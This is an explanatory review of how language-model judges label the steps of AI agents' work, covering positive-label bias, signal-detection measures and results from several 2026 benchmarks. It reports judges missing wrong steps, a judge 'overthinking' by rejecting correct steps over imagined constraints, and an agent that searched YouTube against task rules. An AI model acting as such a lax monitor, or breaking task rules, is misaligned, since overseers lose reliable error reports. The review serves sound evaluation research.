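# Positive-label bias in language-model judges of agent steps, and the confusion of exploratory steps with errors

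## What step-level judges do and how their errors are counted

A step-level judge is a language model that marks each step of another model's work as correct, neutral or wrong. The work may be a solution to a mathematics problem or the record of a software agent's actions. Developers use these judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because a final answer gives little information about where the work went wrong. Studies from 2025 and 2026 found that many judges have a positive-label bias, meaning they mark steps as correct more often than the evidence warrants. These judges have particular trouble with exploratory steps that lead nowhere, which they confuse with both progress and errors.

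### Agents, trajectories and judges

A tool-using agent is a language model that can take actions, such as calling a search engine, querying a database or running a command, and continue based on the results. Its trajectory, or run, is the full record of its messages, tool calls and tool results on one task. A step is one message or action by the agent.

Suppose that on 20 April a customer asks an online shop for a refund, and the shop's agent handles the request in five steps:

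1. The agent looks up the order, which arrived on 12 March.
2. It searches the customer's earlier messages for a complaint about a defect and finds none.
3. It opens the refund policy, which allows returns within 30 days of delivery.
4. It counts 29 days since delivery and promises the customer a refund.
5. Before paying, it runs a date calculator, gets 39 days, and withdraws the promise with an apology.

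Steps 1, 3 and 5 are correct. Step 2 is neutral because the search was sensible but produced nothing useful. Step 4 is wrong. Step 5 counts as correct because the agent repaired its mistake. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies a rule called error propagation to its human-labelled agent runs, under which steps that depend on an earlier mistake count as wrong until the agent corrects it. Under this rule, step 5 would also be wrong if the agent had paid out the money instead.

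An outcome reward model (ORM) scores only the end result. The shop's agent ended up refusing a refund that the policy did not allow, so an ORM should give the whole run full marks, including step 4. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step. "Step-level judge" is a broader term for any model that labels or scores steps, whether developers trained it to do so or only prompted it.

PRMs differ in what they output. The one in *SCI-PRM* (2026), built for scientific reasoning with tools, gives each step a numerical score based on everything before it. The one in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) first writes out its reasoning, then labels every step and the outcome. PRMs also differ in what they measure. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) note in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* that some estimate the chance that a partial run will eventually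 succeed, rather than whether the latest step is correct. In step 4 above, the count is wrong, but an agent that checks its dates before paying still has a good chance of succeeding. A high score for that step would be a mistake if the PRM judges correctness, but might be right if it estimates the chance of success.

The most obvious use of step labels is evaluation, which means finding where an agent fails and how often. Developers also use them for Best-of-N selection, in which they sample N attempts at the same task and keep the one that the judge scores highest. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) did this with up to 1,860 attempts at each of 500 mathematics problems. It scored each attempt by multiplying the probabilities that its steps were correct (five steps at 0.9 each give 0.59), and the top-scoring attempt had the right final answer on 78.2% of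 the problems. Judges can also guide a search while an attempt is still under way, a use that *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) groups with Best-of-N.

Finally, judges are used to train agents through reinforcement learning, with their scores serving as the reward. An outcome reward comes only at the end, and *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) points out that it does not directly indicate the value of any single action. A process reward assigns a value to each action.

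### The three-way label

The labels +1, 0 and −1 come from Lightman and colleagues, who had people mark each step of a solution as positive, neutral or negative. A model based on GPT-4 wrote the solutions to problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions.

The instructions define a neutral step as one that is appropriate in context, reasonable and correct, and that contains only computations that are easy to verify. A positive step meets the same conditions and also makes progress towards the solution. All other steps are negative. For example, an opening line that only restates the problem is neutral and gets a 0.

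The neutral label let the researchers postpone deciding whether such steps were good or bad. When they later needed a single score per solution, they tried both options. Counting neutral steps as good gave the 78.2% above, and counting them as bad gave 77.4%, so they counted them as good. The choice made little difference to picking out a right answer in mathematics, but it meant that an idle step and a useful one counted the same in the final score. Later work on agents kept the three values but changed what the middle one means.

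### Counting a judge's mistakes

The simplest measure of a judge is the share of its labels that match the human ones, which Fan and colleagues call step accuracy (StepAcc). A judge that marks all five steps of the refund run as correct has a StepAcc of 60%. If neutral counts as correct, the same labels score 80%. First-error accuracy (FirstErrAcc) is the share of runs in which the judge finds the same first wrong step as the humans, or agrees with them that there is none. The judge fails the refund run on this measure because it missed step 4.

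Neither figure reveals in which direction a judge errs. For that the correct items and the wrong items need separate counts:

- The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct items that the judge labels correct.
- The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of wrong items that the judge labels wrong.
- The false-positive rate is the share of wrong items that the judge labels correct. With only two labels it equals 1 − TNR.

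"Positive" here means a verdict of "correct". Some papers use it to mean "fault found", so their false-positive and false-negative rates need to be swapped before any comparison.

One more quantity matters, and it belongs to the test set and not to the judge. The base rate is the share of items that are in fact correct. For steps it can be high even when the work as a whole is bad. Only 14.2% of the solutions in PRM800K end in a correct answer, yet 73.1% of the steps are correct, because a solution can go well for a long while before its first mistake (and in most of the dataset the labelling stopped there). Writing *b* for the base rate,

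accuracy = *b* × TPR + (1 − *b*) × TNR.

When *b* is large, TNR has little effect on accuracy. If 900 of 1,000 steps are correct, a judge with a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25% passes 864 of the correct steps and catches 25 of the 100 wrong ones. Its accuracy is 88.9%, although it misses 75 wrong steps. A judge that marks every step correct has an accuracy of 90%. Accuracy also depends on the mix of steps, so with the same TPR and TNR, the first judge's accuracy would drop to 60.5% on a set with 500 correct and 500 wrong steps.

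Two other measures remove the effect of the base rate by giving correct and wrong items equal weight. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports both. Balanced accuracy is the mean of TPR and TNR. Balanced F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × TPR × TNR / (TPR + TNR), which is closer to the lower of the two. The judge in the example has a balanced accuracy of 60.5% and a balanced F1 of 39.7%. Tossing a coin for every step gives 50% on both measures, so this judge does better than chance on balanced accuracy but worse on balanced F1. This pattern is typical of judges with very unequal TPR and TNR, and it is a reason to look at both rates wherever a paper reports them.

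Balanced F1 is easy to confuse with ordinary F1 because several papers on step-level judging just call it "F1". Ordinary F1 combines TPR with precision (the share of passed steps that are correct). Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) stress in *Balanced Accuracy* that it ignores true negatives. With "correct" as the positive class, the example judge has an ordinary F1 of 94.0%, which is lower than the 94.7% for the judge that marks everything correct.

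Collot and colleagues also worked out what a lopsided judge does to comparisons between models. If the true share of correct items is *x*, the share that the judge reports is

*y* = TPR × *x* + (1 − TNR) × (1 − *x*),

so any true difference between two models shrinks by the factor TPR + TNR − 1. In the example that factor is 0.21. Suppose one agent takes correct steps 90% of the time and another 80%. The judge reports 93.9% and 91.8%, and a gap of ten points has become a gap of about two. To see how much the choice of measure matters, the same researchers simulated 100,000 situations in which someone has to pick one of three judges in order to rank five models. Picking by balanced accuracy found the best judge 75.2% of the time, against 67.5% for plain accuracy and 61.7% for ordinary F1.

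TNR is harder to interpret when the judge must name the first wrong step of a solution. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou et al., 2026) uses a version of this test in which a faulty solution counts as a true negative only if the judge identifies the right step. A judge that objects to step 3 when the mistake is in step 5 loses the point, just like one that accepts the whole solution. A low TNR can therefore reflect leniency, failure to locate the error, or both. The 50% expected from a coin toss is also no longer the right baseline, since a random guess is much less likely to pick the right step among many.

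### Poor discrimination or a lenient threshold

A judge can have a TNR of 25% either because it cannot distinguish wrong steps from right ones, or because it can but its threshold for "correct" is too low, so it passes most of the wrong ones.

Suppose a PRM gives every correct step a score above 0.8 and every wrong step a score between 0.6 and 0.7, so its ranking is perfect. If the developer accepts any step that scores above 0.5, all 1,000 steps pass, and the verdicts match those of the judge that marks everything correct, with 90% accuracy and a TNR of zero. Raising the cut-off to 0.75 removes every mistake, but no cut-off would help a judge whose scores for good and bad steps look the same.

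For judges that output scores, one can measure the ranking directly. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct step gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, wherever the cut-off lies; *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) uses it to compare methods of producing step scores. Many judges give only a verdict, though. For these, researchers borrow two quantities from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that began with observers listening or looking for faint signals. Treat a wrong step as the signal. The hit rate *H* is then the TNR, and the false-alarm rate *FA* is 1 − TPR. With *z* as the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the formulas as

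*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*FA*)  and  *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*FA*)].

The sensitivity *d′* measures how well the judge separates right steps from wrong ones, and is zero if it cannot tell them apart. The criterion *c* gives the judge's threshold for flagging a step as wrong. A positive *c* means the judge is lenient, or reluctant to flag steps.

The example judge has *H* = 0.25 and *FA* = 0.04, which gives a *d′* of about 1.08 and a *c* of about 1.21. It has some power to discriminate and a very lenient threshold. If one could shift the threshold to *c* = 0 and leave *d′* alone, the judge would catch about 70 of the 100 wrong steps in place of 25. The price is steep: it would also flag about 266 of the 900 correct steps, where before it flagged 36. (All this assumes that the evidence for right and for wrong steps follows two normal curves of equal spread, which may well fail for a language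 model.)

| Judge, on 1,000 steps with 900 correct | TPR | TNR | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Wrong steps passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example judge | 96% | 25% | 88.9% | 60.5% | 75 |
| The same judge with its threshold at *c* = 0 | 70.5% | 70.5% | 70.5% | 70.5% | about 30 |
| Marks every step correct | 100% | 0% | 90.0% | 50.0% | 100 |
| Flags 1.4% of steps blindly | 98.6% | 1.4% | 88.9% | 50.0% | about 99 |

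Accuracy is misleading for nearly every comparison in this table. It does not distinguish the example judge from one that flags a few steps at random, and it falls when the threshold is shifted to catch most of the errors. Whether that shift is worthwhile depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with a false alarm, which accuracy does not measure.

Thresholds in real judges do vary, sometimes by design. Lightman and colleagues noticed that their large PRM leaned slightly towards positive labels, so when they used it to label data for smaller models, they counted a step as wrong if the PRM gave the negative label a probability above 20%.

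A judge's threshold for flagging errors can also shift unintentionally. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, tested three open-weight models as judges of mathematical solutions, with five wordings of the instruction. Before each new solution, the model's context included a finished exchange in which the model had checked and repaired a different solution. In all 15 combinations of model and wording, the share of correct solutions wrongly flagged was lower than after an unrelated exchange of the same length, by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points.

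An evaluation with only correct solutions would have recorded that as better judging. The researchers also ran 929 faulty solutions, and in the comparisons they print, the judges caught slightly fewer of the errors in those. The criterion shifted towards leniency in all 15 combinations, and in 13 the shift survived a correction for multiple tests. No change in *d′* survived the correction, but the test for *d′* was only half as sensitive, so a small gain in discrimination remains possible. The shift raised balanced accuracy in every combination because the judges had been raising many false alarms to begin with.

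In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, across 168,000 trials on factual questions, and found that it changed both sensitivity (*d′*) and the criterion (*c*). Changing the prompt comes closer to moving the criterion alone. In *Represented but misread* (2026), reordering the answer options shifted *c* by 0.78 on average and *d′* by only 0.16, while adding a sentence that stated the base rate shifted them by 0.42 and 0.13. On this evidence, the criterion depends on both the model and the prompt, so a TNR measured under one prompt is a poor guide to how lenient the same model will be under another.

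## Human-labelled agent runs: judges call too many steps correct

The most direct evidence about judges of agents comes from runs in which people labelled every step. Fan and colleagues built AgentProcessBench, a set of 1,000 such runs with 8,509 labelled steps, and tested 20 language models on it as judges. The judges' mistakes were mostly too lenient, although at least one strong model rejected many correct steps. Smaller human-checked sets from 2026 show similar leniency for agents that operate a computer through its screen, but more mixed results where the judge's instructions ask for strictness.

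### How people labelled the runs

The runs come from 200 tasks, 50 from each of four benchmarks. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. To answer GAIA's research questions, the agent searches the web, reads pages and sometimes opens local files. BFCL, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, tests long sequences of tool calls. τ²-Bench simulates customer-service conversations in which the agent must follow a company's policy.

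Five models attempted every task, giving 250 runs per benchmark: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and two Qwen3 models with 4 and 30 billion parameters. The models succeeded in 161 runs on HotpotQA and 83 on GAIA.

A step gets +1 if it is factually correct and clearly advances the task, 0 if it is reasonable but has little effect, and −1 if it is wrong, harmful or covered by the error-propagation rule.

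Two people labelled each run independently. All the annotators had at least an undergraduate degree in computer science and a year's experience with language models, and had passed a qualifying test. They chose the same label for 89.1% of the steps and settled the rest by discussion. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.767. These two figures imply a chance agreement of about 53%, which is high because one label, +1, is much more common than the others.

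Pilot studies had shown that people disagreed too often on the complicated runs, so Fan and colleagues gave the annotators official solutions and step labels written by DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The annotators do not seem to have copied the models on a large scale, since the final labels match those of the three models on only 66.9% to 72.1% of steps. The models' labels may still have had some influence, which would favour DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2 because Fan and colleagues also tested them as judges, though neither came first.

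### Scores compared with a judge that approves everything

Each judge received the full run, the tool definitions and a prompt. The prompt defined the three labels, gave the error-propagation rule, and told the judge to assess each step only on what the agent could have known at the time. It also told the judge to be a "strict but fair" annotator, so any leniency in the results arose despite that instruction.

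The best judge, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview in thinking mode (where the model reasons at length before answering), reached a StepAcc of 81.6% and a FirstErrAcc of 65.8%. The best of the eleven Qwen3 and LLaMA judges, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507, reached 68.5% and 52.0%. Thinking usually helped. For example, it raised the StepAcc of Qwen3-8B by 6.1 points and its FirstErrAcc by 5.3. The two measures were strongly correlated across judges (0.90 on average), and judges with a higher StepAcc were also better at telling whether the whole run had succeeded.

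A useful comparison for the 81.6% is a judge that always answers +1. Fan and colleagues do not report this baseline, but they give the share of correct steps in successful and failed runs, and the number and average length of those runs. Weighting the shares by run count and length gives the first three rows of this table. The first row is also the StepAcc of the judge that always answers +1.

| | HotpotQA | GAIA | BFCL | τ²-Bench | All four |
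|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct steps (estimate) | 53% | 38% | 77% | 66% | 63% |
| Neutral steps (estimate) | 7% | 9% | 4% | 4% | 5% |
| Wrong steps (estimate) | 40% | 52% | 19% | 30% | 32% |
| StepAcc, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview-Thinking | 75.8% | 79.7% | 81.8% | 83.4% | 81.6% |
| StepAcc, GPT-5.2-Thinking | 72.3% | 70.9% | 64.9% | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| StepAcc, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | 70.0% | 53.1% | 73.2% | 71.8% | 68.5% |
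| StepAcc, Qwen3-4B | 58.6% | 35.8% | 65.0% | 57.9% | 55.9% |

The estimates are rough because Fan and colleagues do not state how they averaged their ratios, and multiplying run counts by average lengths gives about 8,670 steps, while the true number is 8,509. But an error of a point or two would not change much.

Eight of the 20 judges score below the 63% that a judge would get by approving everything. On BFCL, where approving everything would score 77%, 17 of the 20 do worse than that. The three exceptions are Kimi-K2.5-Thinking and the two versions of Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, though the non-thinking Gemini is ahead by less than a point, which is within the error of the estimate. The best judge beats the 77% by only about five points.

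Because few steps are neutral, a judge that never used the 0 label would lose only about five points of StepAcc overall, and about nine on GAIA. A judge can therefore score reasonably well on StepAcc while getting every neutral step wrong.

GAIA is the only set where wrong steps outnumber correct ones. A judge that marked every GAIA step wrong would score about 52%, and ten of the eleven Qwen3 and LLaMA judges score lower than that. This would be a strange result if the judges were too severe. They may still have learned something about errors, since a judge that can partly tell wrong steps from correct ones can easily score lower than a constant answer if its threshold is badly placed.

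All 20 judges are models from early 2026 or before, so their scores are a poor guide to what the strongest models could do by the end of that year. Later results are scarce. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 on mathematical solutions, but its AgentProcessBench results cover only small Qwen3 models. Before any extra training, three of those models had a FirstErrAcc of 42.5%, 43.7% and 41.5%, while Fan and colleagues had measured 44.4%, 44.4% and 46.0% for the same three. Two measurements of the same judge can therefore differ by as much as 4.5 points, so small gaps in the ranking are weak evidence that one judge is better than another.

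### Which way the judges err

StepAcc does not show which way a judge errs, so Fan and colleagues also drew confusion matrices for a Gemini-3-Flash-Preview judge and a Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking judge. Each row covers the steps that people gave one label, such as −1, and shows how the judge labelled them. Both judges gave the label +1 too often in every row, including the rows for wrong and neutral steps. The Qwen judge did this more, and Fan and colleagues name its false positives as the main reason for its lower accuracy. Both judges do worst on neutral steps because the value of such a step often becomes clear only later in the run. Most of their mistakes on these steps are +1 labels.

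The StepAcc figures give some idea of how large the problem could be. If the Qwen judge, with a StepAcc of 68.5%, labels 95% of the correct steps as correct, it could give the right label to only about 24% of the remaining steps. A judge with the top StepAcc, 81.6%, and the same 95% rate would get about 59% of them right. The 95% is an assumption, but a lower value would mean many more false alarms than the confusion matrices suggest.

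Weak judges' scores also rise and fall with the share of correct steps, which is further evidence of leniency. Qwen3-4B does worst on GAIA, where about 38% of the steps are correct, and best on BFCL, where about 77% are. Its score drops 22.8 points from HotpotQA to GAIA, against 2.9 for the non-thinking Gemini. Fan and colleagues attribute the drop between these sets to GAIA's more complex tasks, but a judge that approved every step would also lose about 15 points. Much of Qwen3-4B's decline could therefore be leniency applied to a set with more errors.

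GPT-5.2-Thinking errs the other way on BFCL. Its StepAcc is 64.9%, 12 points below what it would get by approving every step. About 77% of the steps are correct, and it gave +1 to between 54% and 85% of those. The lower figure assumes that it labelled every neutral and wrong step properly, and the upper figure assumes that it mislabelled them all. Its FirstErrAcc is also low, at 44.4% compared with 58.0% for GPT-5.2-Chat, as one would expect from a judge that reports an error before the first real mistake. Fan and colleagues suggest that the chat version benefits from training on dialogue, but too strict a threshold in the thinking version would explain the StepAcc and FirstErrAcc results equally well.

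Some poor scores have causes other than leniency or severity. LLaMA-3.2-3B scores 22.5% on GAIA, less than it would get by labelling every step +1 or every step −1. A judge can score this low only by using the neutral label very often, producing unusable answers, or being wrong more often than chance.

Fan and colleagues include a run in which two judges make opposite mistakes. A customer whose flight to Seattle is late asks for compensation and says she is a Gold member. The agent confirms the delay, then offers her a $50 certificate based on the Gold status she claimed, which it has not checked. It next looks up her account, finds a regular membership, points out the mismatch, and eventually transfers her to a human. The annotators marked only the certificate offer as wrong, accepted the other seven steps, and counted the run as a success.

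Gemini-3-Flash-Preview gave +1 to all eight steps. It matched the annotators on seven of them, a StepAcc of 87.5%, but missed the only error. GPT-5.2 caught the error and gave the right reason for it, but also rejected the last three steps and the run as a whole. One reason it gave was that the customer had not explicitly requested a human agent, although she had asked whether the agent could escalate her case. GPT-5.2 matched only five of the eight labels, but it was right on FirstErrAcc, where Gemini was wrong. GPT-5.2 was therefore the more useful judge for finding where this agent went wrong.

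Across the benchmark, Fan and colleagues sort the common mistakes of judges into five kinds:

- The judge overlooks a false statement or a breach of policy, especially a small one in a long message.
- It overlooks bad reasoning, for instance when the agent keeps repeating a failed action.
- It overlooks a fault in a tool call, such as a malformed argument or the wrong choice of tool.
- It rejects a correct step because it reads too much into a rule or imagines a constraint that does not exist. Fan and colleagues call this overthinking.
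- It misplaces the boundary between acceptable exploration, wasteful repetition and a search that really does have to be exhaustive.

The first three kinds of mistake make a judge too lenient, overthinking makes it too harsh, and mistakes about exploration can do either. Fan and colleagues give no counts, so their list shows that harsh mistakes are common enough to deserve a category, but not how common they are.

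### Long runs and agents that stop early

Judges did worse on long runs. On the longest quarter of runs in each set, StepAcc fell by 3.8 to 13.5 points and FirstErrAcc by 10.8 to 21.7. Gemini-3-Flash-Preview's scores fell a lot with thinking turned off but stayed fairly stable with it on.

Length is probably not the whole cause. In every set except BFCL, failed runs are longer than successful ones, averaging 7.8 steps against 4.0 on GAIA. A far higher share of their steps is also wrong, 62.6% against 12.4% on GAIA. The longest runs therefore tend to contain more wrong steps, which are the ones a lenient judge mislabels. Isolating the effect of length would require comparing long and short runs with the same mix of labels.

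The mix of labels also depends on the agent, and the share of correct steps can mislead when comparing agents. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 had the lowest success rate of the five agents but a relatively high share of correct steps. Fan and colleagues found that it tends to give up early on hard tasks. Suppose two agents make the same fatal mistake at step 3. One stops at step 4, so two of its four steps are correct. The other continues to step 12 without fixing the mistake, and because of error propagation only two of its twelve steps are correct. The second agent has a much lower share of correct steps, although both failed at the same point.

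Early stopping is one reason Fan and colleagues report FirstErrAcc, which ignores everything after the first wrong step. Where that step falls varies by task. In HotpotQA and GAIA, many first errors come near the start, often because the agent makes an invalid tool call or has no workable plan for its search. In τ²-Bench, they tend to come later, when the agent breaks a policy or misreads a new request from the customer. A judge of customer-service runs therefore often has to mark several steps correct and then catch the first error.

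### Agents that use a computer's screen

AgentProcessBench contains only text. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced CUAStepBench, a set of 278 runs by agents that click and type in ordinary applications. The runs cover 177 applications on phones, desktop computers and the web. Humans labelled each of the 5,634 steps correct or wrong, and only about 500 are wrong.

The human labelling standard is generous. A step counts as wrong only if it harms the final result or a later step uses its faulty output, so a detour counts as correct if the agent recovers from it. One annotator checked every label twice. A GPT-5.5 agent then flagged 51 labels, and two people reviewed them, correcting 12 and dropping seven disputed cases. Outcomes were still hard to judge from the screenshots, and an independent expert who judged all 278 runs blind agreed with the final verdict on 80.9% of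 them.

Wan and colleagues tested their own judge, SeekJudge, on the steps, along with two earlier judges, CUAJudge and OS-Themis, to which they added SeekJudge's prompt for labelling steps. They report the share of wrong steps that each judge caught (the TNR) and the share of the steps it flagged that were wrong. Because the set has about 500 wrong steps, we can also estimate the TPR from those two figures.

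| Judge | Wrong steps caught (TNR) | Flags that were right | Correct steps passed (TPR, estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro with Gemini-3.0-Flash | 43.0% | 48.7% | 96% |
| SeekJudge-9B, trained for the task | 33.1% | 44.5% | 96% |
| CUAJudge, GPT-5-mini | 30.6% | 49.5% | 97% |
| SeekJudge, Qwen3-VL-8B | 20.4% | 41.4% | 97% |
| OS-Themis, Qwen3-VL-8B | 14.2% | 17.0% | 93% |
| CUAJudge, Qwen3-VL-8B | 12.6% | 66.7% | 99% |

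All six judges show positive-label bias. Each approves more than 90% of correct steps but misses more than half of the wrong ones. Each also flags fewer steps as wrong than people did, with counts ranging from about 95 to about 440. The best judge's overall accuracy is roughly 91%, which a judge could also get here by approving every step.

The two CUAJudge rows are a good illustration of the difference between discrimination and threshold. With GPT-5-mini, CUAJudge catches more than twice as many wrong steps as with Qwen3-VL-8B. But the sensitivity *d′* works out at about 1.4 for both, and only the criterion *c* differs, at about 1.2 against 1.8. On these estimates, the smaller model separates good steps from bad about as well as the larger one and is just much more reluctant to object. (The estimate for the smaller model rests on only about 95 flags.)

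These numbers have two limitations. Wan and colleagues selected runs whose outcome an earlier version of their own judge was uncertain about, so the errors are probably harder to spot than in ordinary use. The judges also sorted steps into nine classes, three of which counted as wrong. Wan and colleagues say this grouping approximates the human standard, so some of the misses may reflect different definitions of an error.

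They also found that extra screenshots made one judge, CUAJudge (with Qwen3-VL-8B), accept more runs. They took 123 runs in which a single screenshot settled whether the task was complete, and always gave the judge that screenshot. As they added other screenshots from the same run, the share of accepted runs that had succeeded fell from 56% to 45%, while the share of successful runs that the judge accepted rose slightly. Adding meaningless images of the same size did not have this effect. The verdicts concern whole runs, not single steps, but the result suggests that extra detail from a run can make a judge more likely to approve it, even when the judge has the decisive evidence.

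The prompt can affect whether a judge of computer use leans towards approval. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* compares two prompt templates on CUARewardBench, a smaller set in which people labelled only key actions, roughly half as good and half as bad. With the OpenCUA-Reflector template, all ten models tested had a higher TPR than TNR. With SE-WSM, six of eleven had a higher TNR than TPR.

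GPT-5 had a TPR of 92.3% and a TNR of 61.6% with OpenCUA-Reflector, compared with 64.8% and 86.0% with SE-WSM. For Qwen3.6-27B, the rates were 95.1% and 36.6% with OpenCUA-Reflector, and 69.8% and 72.0% with SE-WSM. In signal-detection terms, GPT-5's criterion moved by about 0.9, from lenient to strict, while its *d′* fell by less than 0.3. The same model can therefore judge the same actions leniently or harshly. Fan and colleagues tested every judge on AgentProcessBench with only one prompt.

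### When people check the judges' objections

In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) had language models flag errors in agent runs, then asked people whether each flag was justified. The runs came from τ-bench, an earlier version of the customer-service benchmark, and DA-Code, a set of data-science programming tasks. The judges were GPT-OSS-120B, at low and at high reasoning effort, and Qwen3-235B without reasoning.

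The instructions told each judge to report any error, and also any step that was unnecessary or inefficient. Each judge saw the run only up to the step in question, while the three annotators, all experienced data scientists, could see the whole run. On a first batch of 15 runs that all three labelled, their agreement was 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure comparable to kappa.

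The annotators fully endorsed 555 of the 1,131 flags. In another 289 cases, the judge identified a faulty step but explained the fault badly. The remaining 287, a quarter of the flags, were false alarms, and GPT-OSS-120B at low effort produced 187 of them. False alarms made up 41% of that model's flags at low effort and 16% at high effort, compared with 13% for Qwen3-235B.

This looks like evidence of harshness, and for GPT-OSS-120B at low effort it largely is. But people reviewed only what the judges had flagged, so *Counsel* doesn't directly count missed errors or report a TNR. A judge could have few false alarms because it is accurate or because it rarely flags anything.

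Because the judges assessed the same runs, Pisupati and colleagues can compare them to estimate relative recall. If every flag on a truly faulty step counts as an error found, regardless of the explanation's quality, GPT-OSS-120B found 362 errors at high effort and 266 at low effort, and Qwen3-235B found 216. Qwen3-235B therefore missed at least 146 errors that GPT-OSS-120B found at high effort, so its TNR on these runs cannot be above 60%. It raised few false alarms but was considerably lenient, even under a prompt that told it to report everything.

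At high reasoning effort, GPT-OSS-120B found more real errors than at the lower setting and raised fewer false alarms (68 against 187). Changing only the threshold for flagging a step would have raised both numbers or lowered both, so here the extra reasoning improved the judge's ability to tell faulty steps from sound ones.

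## Neutral steps: rival definitions, and why judges confuse them with progress and with errors

Labelling rules differ on whether an unnecessary step counts as a mistake. Pisupati and colleagues told their judges to report unnecessary steps as faults, while Fan and colleagues gave many such steps a separate label, 0. About 5% of the steps in AgentProcessBench are neutral, and judges handle them worse than any others. This is partly because the label combines two questions, whether a step was sensible and whether it helped, and an exploratory step can easily be sensible without helping.

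### What the label 0 covers

In AgentProcessBench, a reasonable step is neutral in any of these cases:

- An outside failure stops it, as when a valid web address returns a 404 error (page not found).
- It restates what the agent already knows, or sketches part of a plan, without adding anything new.
- Its effect is unclear, and neither plainly helpful nor plainly harmful.

Fan and colleagues added the neutral label to avoid penalising necessary trial and error, because agents often learn the limits of their environment only by trying things.

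Searches are the hardest cases. Acceptable exploration gets 0, wasteful repetition gets −1, and a search that has to be exhaustive gets +1. Suppose an agent is looking for an invoice that could be in any of ten folders. Opening a likely folder and finding it empty is acceptable exploration, while opening the same folder again is wasteful repetition. But if the user asked whether any of the ten folders contains an unpaid invoice, the agent has to open them all, and each empty folder is progress. The action and result are the same in the first and last cases, and only the task differs.

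The judges' prompt contains two further rules. Repeating a failed action typically turns a 0 into a −1 unless the agent meaningfully changes the attempt. A false statement may get a 0 if nothing later in the run relies on it.

Neutral steps are a weak sign that a run is failing. On HotpotQA they make up 9.9% of the steps in failed runs and 3.7% in successful ones, and on GAIA the shares are 10.2% and 6.7%. The pattern is the same on τ²-Bench, but on BFCL the two shares are nearly equal.

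### Why judges get neutral steps wrong

The two judges with confusion matrices often mislabeled neutral steps as correct, and their labels varied more for neutral steps than for correct or wrong ones. Fan and colleagues attribute this to delay, because the value of a neutral step depends on whether the agent later uses what it found, whether the agent's uncertainty fell, and whether another action would have worked equally well.

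In the refund run from the first section, for example, the agent searched for a complaint about a defect before it had read the refund policy. If the policy had allowed late returns of faulty goods, the empty search would have been useful because it would have ruled out that exception. The policy turned out to have no such exception, so the search contributed nothing, but nobody could have known that at step 2.

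The judges saw the complete run, but their prompt forbade hindsight. A judge therefore has to assess a step's effect on progress while ignoring the part of the record that shows it. The rule about false statements conflicts with this ban, because a judge can only find out whether later steps rely on a statement by reading those steps.

The annotators had more information, since their official solutions often show which searches lead to the answer. If this knowledge influenced their labels, a judge that followed the prompt would disagree with them on exactly the steps whose value becomes clear only later.

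Delay also does not explain why so many of the mistakes are +1 labels. The prompt assigns 0 to steps whose effect is unclear, so a judge that ignores later steps and cannot tell whether a search helped should answer 0. Two other causes fit better. One is general leniency, since the same judges also give +1 to too many wrong steps. The other is that the definitions overlap. A step can earn +1 by advancing the task through a correct tool call, and a sensible search that finds nothing is also a correct tool call, so a judge that checks only whether the call was sound will give it +1.

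The human labels may also be less reliable for neutral steps. Before discussion, the two annotators disagreed on about 930 steps, and the whole benchmark contains only about 450 neutral ones, so they could have disagreed on most of the neutral steps despite their high overall agreement. When a separate group relabelled 100 runs without seeing any models' suggestions, its labels matched the originals on 84.1% of steps.

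### Newer judges with the same three labels

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied the same scheme to a different kind of agent in *Sandboxed Coding Agents are Competitive Omni-modal Task Solvers*. Their agents had to use tools such as transcription programs to answer questions about video and audio, because the underlying models could read only text and images. The human-labelled set has 200 runs with 6,268 steps, and its rubric keeps both the error-propagation rule and the ban on hindsight.

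In one run, the agent had to work out the distance between a place named on a campus sign and another named in an audio guide. Its first speech-recognition tool returned nothing intelligible. It also tried to find the recording on YouTube, which broke the rules. Another transcription program finally produced the name of a sports facility in Plano, Texas, and the agent reached the correct answer of 169 km. Under the rubric, a reasonable attempt that fails because of a tool's limits is neutral. The first transcription attempt fits that description, but its failure also gave the agent a reason to try a different tool.

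Five models labelled every step of the 200 runs. For the 100 runs with a wrong answer, they also named the main type of error.

| Judge | Step labels matching the human ones | Error types matching the human ones |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74.6% | 84.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.7% | 83.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 63.6% | 78.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 60.5% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 58.8% | 65.7% |

GPT-5.5 came first, but it beat GPT-5.4 on step labels by only about 56 steps. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was nearly as good as these two at naming what went wrong in a run, but about 14 points worse than GPT-5.5 at labelling the steps. Knowing why a run failed is evidently not enough to tell its wrong, idle and useful steps apart.

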